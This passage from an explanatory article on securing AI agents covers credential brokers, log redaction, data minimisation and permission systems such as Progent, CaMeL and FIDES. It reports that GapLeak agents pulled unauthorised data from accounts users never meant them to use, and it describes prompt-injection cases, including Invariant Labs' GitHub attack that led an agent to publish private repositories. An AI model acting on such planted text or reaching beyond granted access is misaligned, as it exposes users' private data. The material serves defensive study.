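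According to Ubl and Arora, a proxy that injects secrets prevents someone from copying them and using them elsewhere, but hostile code can still make unexpected calls through the proxy while the system is running. In the design from *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy, which limits how often the agent may call, where it may connect and how much it may send. These limits can slow the theft of a large database, but they won't stop one short request that deletes something important.

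Hiding a credential from the agent still helps, because misuse is easier to contain than theft. An attacker who copies a bearer token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas one who can only influence the agent loses access when the session ends. In the second case, every request also passes through a point where the company can record and block it. Scopes and approvals, which a later section covers, can limit what those requests may do.

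### Secrets in tool results

A broker controls outgoing requests, but a reply can also contain a secret. Some services require a program to exchange its permanent key for a temporary session token. Anthropic's proxy replaces a placeholder with the permanent key in the outgoing request, but it makes no substitution in the reply, so the temporary token reaches the sandbox in plain form. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

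Docker has an option that causes the same exposure. If a developer turns off masking for an OAuth login, the real token response enters the sandbox. Some programs may require this, but Docker warns that it reduces the isolation of credentials.

One of OpenAI's examples raises a similar question. The model is asked to send a fake key to `httpbin.org`, which returns the headers it receives, and to report what it sees. The proxy would insert the key because the example lists that site as an approved destination. Unless the proxy also masks the reply, the key would enter the model's context in the tool's result. OpenAI states that raw secrets don't appear in that context, but doesn't explain how the proxy treats replies or show the model's answer.

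Kenney and colleagues sent requests to the same site, but it was an unapproved destination in their test, so the vault added no credential that the site could repeat. Their result therefore doesn't show what would happen if an approved destination, such as GitHub's API, included the request's headers in an error message.

Hidden parameters have the same weakness because a tool can print the token it receives, as hundreds of skills in Chen and colleagues' study did. LangChain's `return_direct` option sends a tool's output to the user without calling the model again, but it is not a safe way to deliver a secret because LangChain still stores the output as a message. If the model called another tool in the same step without that option, it also reads all the results.

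The safest fix is to write tools that return only what the task needs. The refund tool can return the issue number and drop the rest of GitHub's reply. Where a developer can't change the tool, the broker can search replies for the secrets it holds. This catches exact copies of those secrets, but not a token the service has just issued.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Because a secret may still leak, developers also limit how long a stolen copy works. They can use tokens that expire soon, replace keys regularly (rotation) or cancel a key at the service that issued it (revocation). Speed matters, since Chen and colleagues judged 89.6% of the credentials that leaked from skills to be immediately exploitable.

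If a token expires within an hour, a thief can use it for at most that long, but a job that runs overnight needs a new one several times. The broker can hold a refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens, as Anthropic's vault does for MCP servers that use OAuth. If the exchange fails, the developer can use a diagnostic request that Anthropic provides to find out whether the service is briefly unavailable or the user must log in again. If a service offers only permanent API keys, somebody has to rotate them by hand or write software to do it.

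Google goes further by giving each agent a certificate that is valid for 24 hours and tying the agent's Google Cloud access tokens to it. Unlike a bearer token, a stolen token fails without the matching certificate and its private key. This protection covers tokens for Google's own cloud, but not a GitHub token that passes through Google's vault. According to Google Cloud, a replacement agent gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so someone has to grant its permissions again and manually delete the old agent's grants.

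Rotating a key only helps once running agents switch to the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* states that running sessions pick up a changed key on their next call. In OpenClaw, commands that run through its gateway use a snapshot of the stored credentials taken at the first such command in a run, so replacing or deleting a key takes effect only in a new run. A developer who responds to a leak by revoking the old key may therefore have to interrupt the agent's work.

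Deleting a key from a vault also doesn't revoke it. The vault can no longer supply the key, but a stolen copy works until the issuing service rejects it. To revoke a GitHub token, the developer has to cancel it at GitHub, and anything else that uses it then stops working. Giving each agent its own token makes this less disruptive, but the developer then has more tokens to manage.

A vault makes credentials easier to rotate because it keeps one copy of each instead of many, but it also gives attackers a single valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted applications. Hugging Face advised affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took or used every secret.

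Access to the vault also needs protection. In a June 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could start a session that used the credentials stored there. Someone who stole that key would not see a stored GitHub token, but could have an agent use it. A leaked Anthropic key could therefore be as damaging as a leak of all the credentials stored in the workspace.

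### Redacting logs

Logging can recreate the copies of a credential that a broker was meant to eliminate. The broker handles the real token, so a log of its outgoing requests may contain the token even when the agent's log does not. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authentication headers, cookies, secrets in query parameters, and signed web addresses (links that grant access to anyone who has them) from logs. The log should keep the connection's name, the decision to allow or refuse the request, and an identifier that links related entries.

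Once someone corrects the FRED connection, the vault will put the key in a query parameter of the URL. Web servers and proxies commonly log URLs, and a filter that removes only the `Authorization` header would leave the key in plain text.

Redaction also makes faults harder to find. If a service rejects a request, the developer may want to know whether the broker sent the wrong token, sent it in the wrong place or sent none. The log can record which connection the broker used and whether it put the token in a header or a query parameter, without recording the token itself. Those details would have been enough to diagnose the FRED failure.

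Conversation records are harder to clean than headers, because a secret can appear anywhere in them. *SlotGuard* reports that ordinary redaction with placeholders can miss a secret inside a longer string or one that reappears in a later message, and that it can also remove harmless text that resembles a secret and destroy structure the model needs. *SlotGuard* instead replaces each secret with an invented value in the same format and tracks references to it across the conversation. An invented key is less likely to confuse the model than a placeholder, but the filter still has to recognise the real key first. A broker avoids that problem for the keys it holds, but the filter still has to recognise any token that a user pastes into the chat.

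## How can a tool be given only the data it needs?

A credential broker can hide the GitHub token from the model because the model doesn't need to read the token to write the refund issue. The developer's remarks about the angry customer are harder to hide because they are in the conversation that explains the bug. Keeping them out of the issue requires data minimisation, the rule that software should use or pass on only the data a task needs. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contains the same rule.

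Developers can apply it at four points on the way to a tool:

| Where | Who makes the cut | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an earlier tool | That tool's developer, or a separate model that reads the result first | A later step needs a missing field |
| The context the model reads | The host, or a separate model that filters the user's data | The agent has to ask the user again |
| The arguments of a call | Software between the model and the tool | The tool receives a valid but useless value |
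| A handoff | The developer, or the model that writes the summary | The new agent misunderstands its task |

### Tool results

Trimming a tool's result protects every later step, because the model can't copy data that never entered its context. The file-reading tool in the auditor example could have returned only the payment date, but its developer can't know which field the next user will want. The tool could let the model choose which fields to return, but the model might then select all of them.

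Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can keep large results out of the context until the model needs them. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, explains that the kit stores such a result separately and shows the model only a name and a summary. The model can call a tool to load the contents, which by default leave the context after the task. Google designed this mainly for speed and cost, but it also keeps the model from leaking the details of a record it never opens, though the model reads the whole record once it opens it.

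A reply can also contain data that belongs to the server. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of 10,655 MCP servers, warns that a server can expose private data by returning it. The server's code then contains no explicit outbound request, so a reviewer can easily miss the leak.

Tool developers can also leave fields out of the schema. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test for agents, the server fixes the sender of each e-mail, so the model has no sender field to fill in. The recipient and the text are separate fields, which makes it easier for a checking program to judge whether the text suits the recipient. The test checks only tools that transmit data to a destination, on the assumption that search and retrieval tools can't leak data. That assumption is wrong when an outside company runs the search, as with the weather request that named a cancer hospital.

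### The model's context

A host can filter the user's data before the agent talks to an outside party. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. One reads the user's profile and selects the data that suit the task. The other receives only this selection and talks to the outside party, so an agent booking a restaurant might receive the user's phone number but not their medical history. The user states the task before the conversation starts, which prevents the outside party from influencing the selection.

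In their tests, an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, and only 45% after a single manipulative question. The agent with the filter protected 97% and lost little usefulness. But the invented profiles consisted of labelled fields, such as a name or a dietary restriction, which are easier to sort than a long conversation.

The context-minimisation pattern instead removes text once it has served its purpose. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to manipulate it into offering a large discount:

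1. The model turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers.
2. The system runs the query and removes the message from the context.
3. The model writes its answer without the message, so the manipulative text can no longer affect the wording or the price.

The message can still influence the query, because the model reads it in the first step. For a similar chatbot at a furniture shop, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest keeping only a sanitised version of the request. The pattern can also make answers worse, since the model loses access to any details from the customer that aren't in the query. It is meant to resist prompt injection, but it also reduces leaks, because the model can't copy a card number from a deleted message into a later call.

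Early removal matters because the model rereads its context at every step. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this on AgentDojo tasks that took an unprotected agent four steps. Attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first step, 15.38% when it arrived in the second, and 5.88% when it arrived in the third.

### Separate contexts for separate tools

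Operating systems give each program its own memory, so one program can't read another's data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it studied, whose tools all shared one context.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each app its own model and memory. A central hub passes data between apps and asks the user for permission. In one test, a user told a health app about their asthma and recent heart surgery, then asked a travel app to book a flight. In an ordinary system, the model sent the travel app the user's name and medical details. In IsolateGPT, the hub asked for permission to share the same data, and the user refused.

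The travel app then had too little information to complete the booking and requested more. Isolation let the user stop the transfer, but it did not separate the data an airline needs, such as a name, from data it doesn't need, such as a diagnosis. A user who approves every request would still expose the medical details.

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, relies less on the user. Its main agent creates a worker agent for each tool call, and the worker reads the result in its own context. Only values that match a fixed format return to the main agent. In the auditor example, a worker could read the transaction record and return a single date. With this separation alone, 2.19% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, and additional checks lowered the rate to 0.78%. However, a format limits the damage only if it is narrow, because a free-text field could carry the whole record back.

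An agent that starts with little data may also be able to fetch more. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied web forms with fields for information the user has not supplied. Agents often looked for it in accounts or files that they could reach but the user had not meant them to use. On average, they disclosed unauthorised data in about 37% of cases. Instructions to use only authorised sources reduced task success to 30%, and agents still disclosed too much in 77% of the completed tasks. Checking each field immediately before submission eliminated over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering success further.

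### Rewriting the arguments

ToolMinimize, the software that Li and Xu built after measuring how often models over-share, also acts at the last moment. It intercepts each call after the model has written it and before the tool receives it, so neither the model nor the tool has to change. It works in four stages:

1. **Classify.** The program searches the arguments for ten kinds of sensitive personal data, including health, finances, location and family ties. It uses more than 40 text patterns, together with rules for recognising names, places and sensitive facilities.
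2. **Score.** It calculates a privacy cost for the call and logs it.
3. **Analyse.** It reads the tool's schema to decide what the tool needs. It marks optional fields with sensitive data for removal and applies special rules to required fields. For example, a weather tool needs only a city.
4. **Rewrite.** It changes the arguments and passes the call on. If this fails, it blocks the call by default.

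The program has four ways to change a value:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove | Delete an optional note about a cardiology appointment |
| Generalise | Replace a street address with "New York, NY" |
| Substitute | Replace a real e-mail address with `user@example.com` |
| Truncate | Shorten a nine-digit US postcode to five digits |

### The privacy cost of a call

In slightly simplified notation, the cost of a call is

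$$PC = \sum_j S(p_j) \times E \times N(p_j)$$

where each $p_j$ is a sensitive item that the program has found.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Sensitivity of the item | From 1 for indirect hints to 4 for health, financial and identifying data |
| $E$ | Exposure, which depends on who runs the tool | 0.2 on the user's device, 0.5 for the same provider's remote server, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-protection contract, 1 for one without |
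| $N$ | Necessity | 0 if the tool needs the item, 1 if it doesn't |

The scale for necessity may look backwards, but it ensures that only unneeded data adds to the cost. In Li and Xu's weather example, the company that runs the tool has no data-protection contract, and the schema states that a city is enough:

| Item in the `location` argument | $S$ | $E$ | $N$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
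| 1275 York Avenue | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode 10065 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **10** |

ToolMinimize replaces all three with "New York, NY". The city is also location data, but the tool needs it, so $N$ is 0 and the cost falls to 0. The company still learns which city the user asked about.

The weights are judgements, and adding the items up ignores that a name and a diagnosis reveal more together than separately. Li and Xu therefore use the score to rank protection methods. The ranking stayed the same under 110 variations of the weights.

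### Facts that patterns miss

A pattern scanner can detect a card number by its fixed form, which the hospital's name lacks. Even if a scanner labels the name as an organisation, the label doesn't indicate that the hospital treats cancer or that a weather tool doesn't need the name.

ToolMinimize addresses the first problem with a list of sensitive facilities and rules that link, for example, "bankruptcy attorney" to the user's finances. The list and rules accounted for only 4 of the 464 items found in Li and Xu's tests. Analysing what each tool needs inside its required fields helped more, raising the number of items removed or generalised from 234 to 278. This suggests that, at least in these scenarios, knowing the tool's purpose helps more than a longer list of sensitive words.

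### Results

Li and Xu gave 90 invented scenarios to three models, which produced 307 tool calls. Rewriting the calls with ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 90.0% for GPT-4o, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet and 81.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every rewritten call still matched its schema and kept the fields marked as necessary. The typical delay was under two milliseconds.

They also tested it with 25 schemas from public MCP servers, including those of GitHub, Shopify and Zoom. None of the schemas stated the minimum data the tool needed, but the cost still fell by 79.0%.

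On 60 scenarios with simulated model output, they compared ToolMinimize with two simpler approaches:

| Protection | Average cost remaining | Scenarios with valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 100% |
| Scanner for personal data | 4.29 | 100% |
| Block calls that send highly sensitive data to outside companies | 0.47 | 3% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

Blocking reduced exposure slightly more than rewriting did, but it made the agent almost useless because nearly every scenario contained highly sensitive data. Rewriting lets the weather request go ahead without the hospital's name.

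### Limits of ToolMinimize

The program can only remove sensitive items it detects. Its recall, the share of those items it finds, ranged from 0.43 for direct identifiers to 0.70 for locations. The reductions above overstate the protection because they exclude missed items, which reach the tool unchanged. For example, if a set of calls contains 100 unneeded items and the program finds 70 and removes 90% of those, 37 still reach the tools. An optional language-analysis component raised recall for direct identifiers to about 0.74 and added 26 milliseconds.

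ToolMinimize also relies on publishers to write honest schemas. MCP has no standard way to state the minimum data a tool needs, so when a schema lacks this information, the program's scoring treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. A publisher that wants more data can declare more fields required. The program flags schemas that mark every field as necessary, but a publisher could presumably avoid this by leaving one unmarked.

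The basic version handles free text poorly. In the 60 scenarios, every call that sent an e-mail or message scored 0, even if it contained private details, because the whole text counted as necessary. The refund issue has the same problem, since removing its text would lose the bug report and keeping it could publish the customer's name.

Li and Xu therefore added an optional check in which GPT-4o judges each item separately and the program removes only the unneeded ones. The check raised the reduction on live calls to 85.1–95.6%, but it took about 0.8 seconds per call. It also sends the sensitive text to another model, which may belong to a company that had not already received it.

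Valid arguments don't guarantee a useful result. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four failed because the program had removed an address that a map tool needed. On 50 scenarios modelled on another privacy test, only 60% of the rewritten calls had valid arguments. The program also changed 2 of 20 harmless inputs. None of these figures measures user satisfaction.

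Prompt injection is outside ToolMinimize's threat model, which covers honest tools whose operators may study or keep what they receive, and people who can observe the traffic. It might remove a diagnosis from an e-mail that planted text had caused the agent to write. But it doesn't try to establish whether the user wanted the e-mail sent. (Permission policies, which the next section covers, address that question.)

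### Filtered handoffs

The agent that writes release notes in the refund example needs to know what the fix changes for users, but not which customer complained.

OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a new agent normally sees the entire conversation. A developer can supply an `input_filter`, a function that receives the history and returns the part to pass on. OpenAI provides a ready-made filter that removes tool calls, but it wouldn't help here because the customer's name is in the developer's message.

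Google's ADK also passes on the full context by default, but its `none` setting omits the history. According to Google's *IncludeContents*, the system instructions and the list of tools remain, so this setting wouldn't remove a key written into the instructions. In *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a developer reported that the previous agent's output still appeared with `none` selected. This single report may not apply to current versions, but it is a good reason to check what the new agent receives.

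In LangChain, developers must choose which messages to pass between separate agents. According to its documentation, cutting too much can corrupt the history. Every tool call in a model's input should have a reply. A handoff is a tool call, so the new agent may behave unpredictably if the handoff's reply is missing. LangChain recommends passing only that call and its reply, with a summary if the new agent needs more.

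LangChain's *Subagents* describes a different arrangement, in which a main agent keeps the conversation and calls other agents as tools. Each of these agents starts with a clean context and receives only the input that the main agent writes. The history is therefore not forwarded automatically, but the main agent can still include data that the other agent doesn't need.

A fixed form leaves less room for unnecessary details. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that reads incoming e-mail and has one tool, which saves a summary. The summary has fields for the sender, the subject, the main content and any actions required. A program checks the summary, and a second agent then acts on it without reading the original e-mail. The main content field can still include unnecessary details, because a program that checks the format can't tell which details matter.

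Filters can also limit what an agent sends back. *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, describes a filter that returns only an agent's last message to the shared conversation. The pages a web-browsing agent has read then stay out of the other agents' contexts.

### Less context and task success

An agent given less information may misunderstand its task. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argues that agents working together should share their full histories. In Yan's example, two agents each build part of a copy of Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the original request may not prevent this, because earlier messages and tool results can also affect what the task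 means.

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported more mixed results. Cognition's code reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that had written the code. The reviewer found an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. Yan suggests that a shorter context helps the model notice details and that the reviewer is freer to question the original instructions. But when an agent consulted a stronger model for advice, sharing the full context worked better. Yan gives no measurements comparing these arrangements.

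Apart from any privacy risk, long contexts can reduce accuracy. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing population health whose database queries became less accurate as conversations grew. A single search, for type 2 diabetes, returned more than 400 medical concepts. Helper agents with fresh contexts now run these searches and return only a shortlist.

Two of the isolation systems showed no loss of usefulness in their developers' tests. AgentSys completed 64.36% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63.54% for an unprotected agent. On tasks that required several apps to work together, IsolateGPT and an ordinary system both produced correct final results 95% of the time. IsolateGPT took longer, but the increase was under 30% for about three quarters of requests.

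These results are more encouraging than those for privacy instructions, which often lowered task success considerably. But the test tasks had clear goals, which made it easier to tell which data a step needed. Yan's objection applies more to open-ended work, such as designing software, where a detail from an early message may turn out to matter hours later.

Narrow contexts can also reduce safety. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that splitting a harmful request among specialised agents sometimes made them less likely to refuse it.

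Developers can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and usefulness by treating their own agents differently from outside tools. Agents within one application can share a long history when the work requires it, while software such as ToolMinimize checks each call that leaves the application. The shared history would still create extra copies of private data in logs and memory, and the check would miss some of the data it should remove.

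## How do narrow permissions limit the harm when an agent is deceived?

Software that trims a tool call's arguments doesn't check whether the user wanted the call. If planted text gets the agent to make an unwanted call, the harm depends on what the agent's credentials and the software around it allow. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two rules for limiting such harm. Least privilege, which Zhao and colleagues found missing from MCP, limits what the agent can access. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, so an attacker can't bypass the check.

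Neither rule depends on the model recognising an attack, which matters because attackers who can adapt their text still succeed fairly often against models that resist fixed attacks.

### Two tokens for the refund issue

Suppose the developer can give the agent one of two GitHub tokens. One has the broad `repo` permission and covers every repository the developer can use. The other covers only issues in the `billing` repository. The agent can file the refund issue with either token. While searching for duplicates, it reads and follows instructions that the contractor has planted in an issue.

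| What the planted text asks for | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in another private repository | Works | GitHub refuses |
| Publish private code in a public repository | Works | GitHub refuses |
| Change the billing code | Works | GitHub refuses |
| Rewrite or close other issues in `billing` | Works | Works |
| Copy the angry customer's name from the chat into an issue | Works | Works |

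GitHub enforces the narrow token's limits, so they hold even if the text has completely deceived the model. But the token can't protect data already in the context, and it doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. If the agent can send e-mail, it can still send the customer's name to anyone.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in the second row of the table on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker filed an issue in a developer's public repository, and the developer asked an agent to check the open issues. The agent then read the developer's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. If the developer had chosen "always allow" for tool calls, the agent did this without asking for confirmation. Beretta and colleagues call it a permission flaw, not a bug in GitHub's server or in the model. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National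 Security Agency also blames users for granting blanket access instead of permissions for specific repositories or operations.

### Scopes that start small

A scope is the set of actions and data that a credential permits. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a client start with a minimal set of scopes for low-risk reading. When the agent first attempts a more sensitive action, the server specifies the required scope, and the client requests authorisation again. For the refund issue, the agent could search for duplicates with a read-only token, and the developer would grant write access when the new issue was ready.

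The same guidance has an exception that can undo this. If a server doesn't name a scope at the start, the client requests every scope the server lists. The guidance justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the user and the login service should decide. It describes this as compatible with least privilege, but also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this and the user clicks through the consent page, the agent has full access from the first call.

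An agent's set of scopes also tends to grow. When a client requests a new scope, it should include the ones it already has, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. A long-running agent can therefore end up with a token as broad as if the client had requested every scope at the start.

People add to this growth by forgetting to remove permissions. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* (2025) describes a developer who grants an agent write access for a temporary test. The access stays, and the agent later merges a malicious contributor's change into the main code without review. OWASP recommends granting narrow permissions that expire, such as access to only feature branches instead of the whole repository.

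### Tokens for one user and one server

If a company's MCP server uses one powerful token for all its users, any user's agent can reach everything that token covers. Under per-user authorisation, the server acts with the rights of the person who made the request, so an agent working for a junior employee can't open the finance director's files, even if it follows planted instructions. OWASP also recommends a separate identity for each agent, so that logs record which agent acted.

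A token should also work at only one server. Microsoft's *Insufficient Authentication & Authorization* gives the example of a company with one MCP server for staff records and another for accounts, both of which accept tokens from the same login service. If the accounts server checks only that a token is valid, someone who has obtained a token for staff records can use it to read the accounts.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires each server to reject tokens issued for a different server. This works only if the login service supports it, and not all login services do.

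The protocol also bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. If a server needs to call GitHub, it must use a separate token that GitHub's login service issued for that purpose. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons:

- GitHub may wrongly assume that the MCP server has already checked the token.
- The client can bypass limits and monitoring that depend on knowing who the token was for.
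- GitHub's logs may attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- A thief with a stolen token can use the MCP server as a relay for taking data out.

These rules limit what a thief can do with a token, but they do little about a deceived agent, because the agent presents the right token to the right server. Stopping the agent requires examining the call itself.

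### Progent

Progent is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, first described it in April 2025 and have since revised it. A policy for the refund issue might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
allow search_issues when owner = "example-co"
                     and repo  = "billing"
allow issue_write   when method = "create"
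                     and owner  = "example-co"
                     and repo   = "billing"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. If the contractor's text leads the model to request a file from another repository, the call fails even though the broad token would allow it. The agent receives an error message and can carry on with the refund issue. The rules don't restrict `body`, though, so the agent could still write the customer's name there.

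Progent has a language model write such a policy from each user request, so that nobody has to write it by hand. The model does this before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. Some tasks need more access later. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail, and the e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a new policy, which an attacker may influence because the model has now read outside text.

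Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can determine whether any possible call would satisfy a set of logical conditions. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A rule that limits Slack messages to the user's own account passes without approval because it narrows the policy. Someone has to approve a rule that adds permission to send e-mail, since that widens the policy. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates widened the policy.

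With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

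The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent automatically accepted every wider policy, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about approval therefore did not apply, and the result depended partly on the model that wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

### CaMeL

A rule may allow the agent to send e-mail without specifying the recipient, because the user has asked it to look up the address. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks where such values come from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL builds on his earlier two-model design. In that design, a privileged model reads only the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't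 call tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a transaction record to the auditor, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the auditor's address", notes)
record  = read_file("transaction")
send_email(to=address, body=record)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the notes. But the attacker can trick the quarantined model into returning a different address, and the original two-model design would have sent the record there.

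CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Here, `address` comes from notes that an outsider can edit. The policy can allow the e-mail if the address is on the user's trusted list and require the user's approval if it isn't.

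*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without these policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. Adding them stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Separating the two models didn't always protect the plan either. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool. The program could carry out any instructions in the file, so whoever had written the file could control the agent.

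### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, puts labels on data and lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything that the agent makes from several pieces inherits the strictest combination. It is untrusted if any ingredient is untrusted, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result:

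$$\text{readers}(x \text{ combined with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it.
- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data out only if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

Suppose the contractor's text gets the agent to copy a file from another private repository into a billing issue. Only the developer and one colleague may read the file, but the contractor can read the issue. FIDES blocks the call because it breaks the permitted-flow rule, whereas a credential broker would have let it through.

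If the agent's context became untrusted as soon as it read the contractor's issue, the trusted-action rule would also block legitimate work. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name but not its contents. To check for duplicates, it can have an isolated model return yes or no for whether an existing issue reports the same bug. The contractor could still cause a wrong answer and stop the agent from filing the report, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions. The planning model can also read a variable's contents, but its context then counts as untrusted.

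In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring marked three attacks as successful with the policies on, but the researchers discounted these after inspecting them.

The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

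| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Variables recovered part of the loss in three of the four applications. In travel, GPT-4o often handled them badly, and using the reasoning model o1 instead raised the result from 41% to 68%, so better models may reduce the loss further. But some failures are intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

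Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't defend against a hostile tool publisher. None of these three systems could have caught postmark-mcp, which added its hidden recipient after receiving a normal call. FIDES also tracks data but not every inference from the agent's behaviour, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may learn a little about the private data that led to those choices.

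### Outside tests and later versions

*SecureClaw* (June 2026) and *Kairos* (October 2026), which present competing defences, reran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo. The table shows their results beside those of Progent's and CaMeL's developers, who used GPT-4o.

| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 1.0% | About the same as without it |
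| Progent | *SecureClaw* | At least 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Progent | *Kairos* | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 0% | 41.0–59.0%, depending on the application |

In the *Kairos* tests, the same agent without protection completed 87.0% of tasks and fell for 28.3% of attacks. Progent lowered task success by about five percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by more than half. Both research teams had a reason to make older systems look weak, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the older systems' code to its own test. But both papers found that CaMeL stops more attacks and Progent lets the agent complete more tasks.

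Such comparisons may also exaggerate how much strict policies limit an agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that these comparisons count a task as failed when a policy blocks a call, even if a user would have approved it. The unprotected agent never needs approval. In practice, many products ask the user before an agent does anything consequential, and policies can reduce how often they ask.

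Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model the policies that apply, so that the model can choose actions that comply with them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. Because CaMeL plans before seeing any results, the researchers had to add to each tool's description the exact format of its output. They consider this a small, one-time job for a developer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a graphical interface. It reports that the models must process extra text equal to 1.88 times the unprotected agent's amount with CaMeL and 29.6 times with FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step. Some attacks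 that altered the picture on the screen still worked.

### Policies are hard to write

A policy covers only the cases its author anticipated. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a rule that checked the destination of each call by looking for arguments with names such as `recipient`, `to` and `email`. AgentDojo's e-mail tool calls its arguments `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the rule missed them. A rule that blocked every unfamiliar argument would have been safer, but it would have stopped legitimate e-mail until somebody corrected it.

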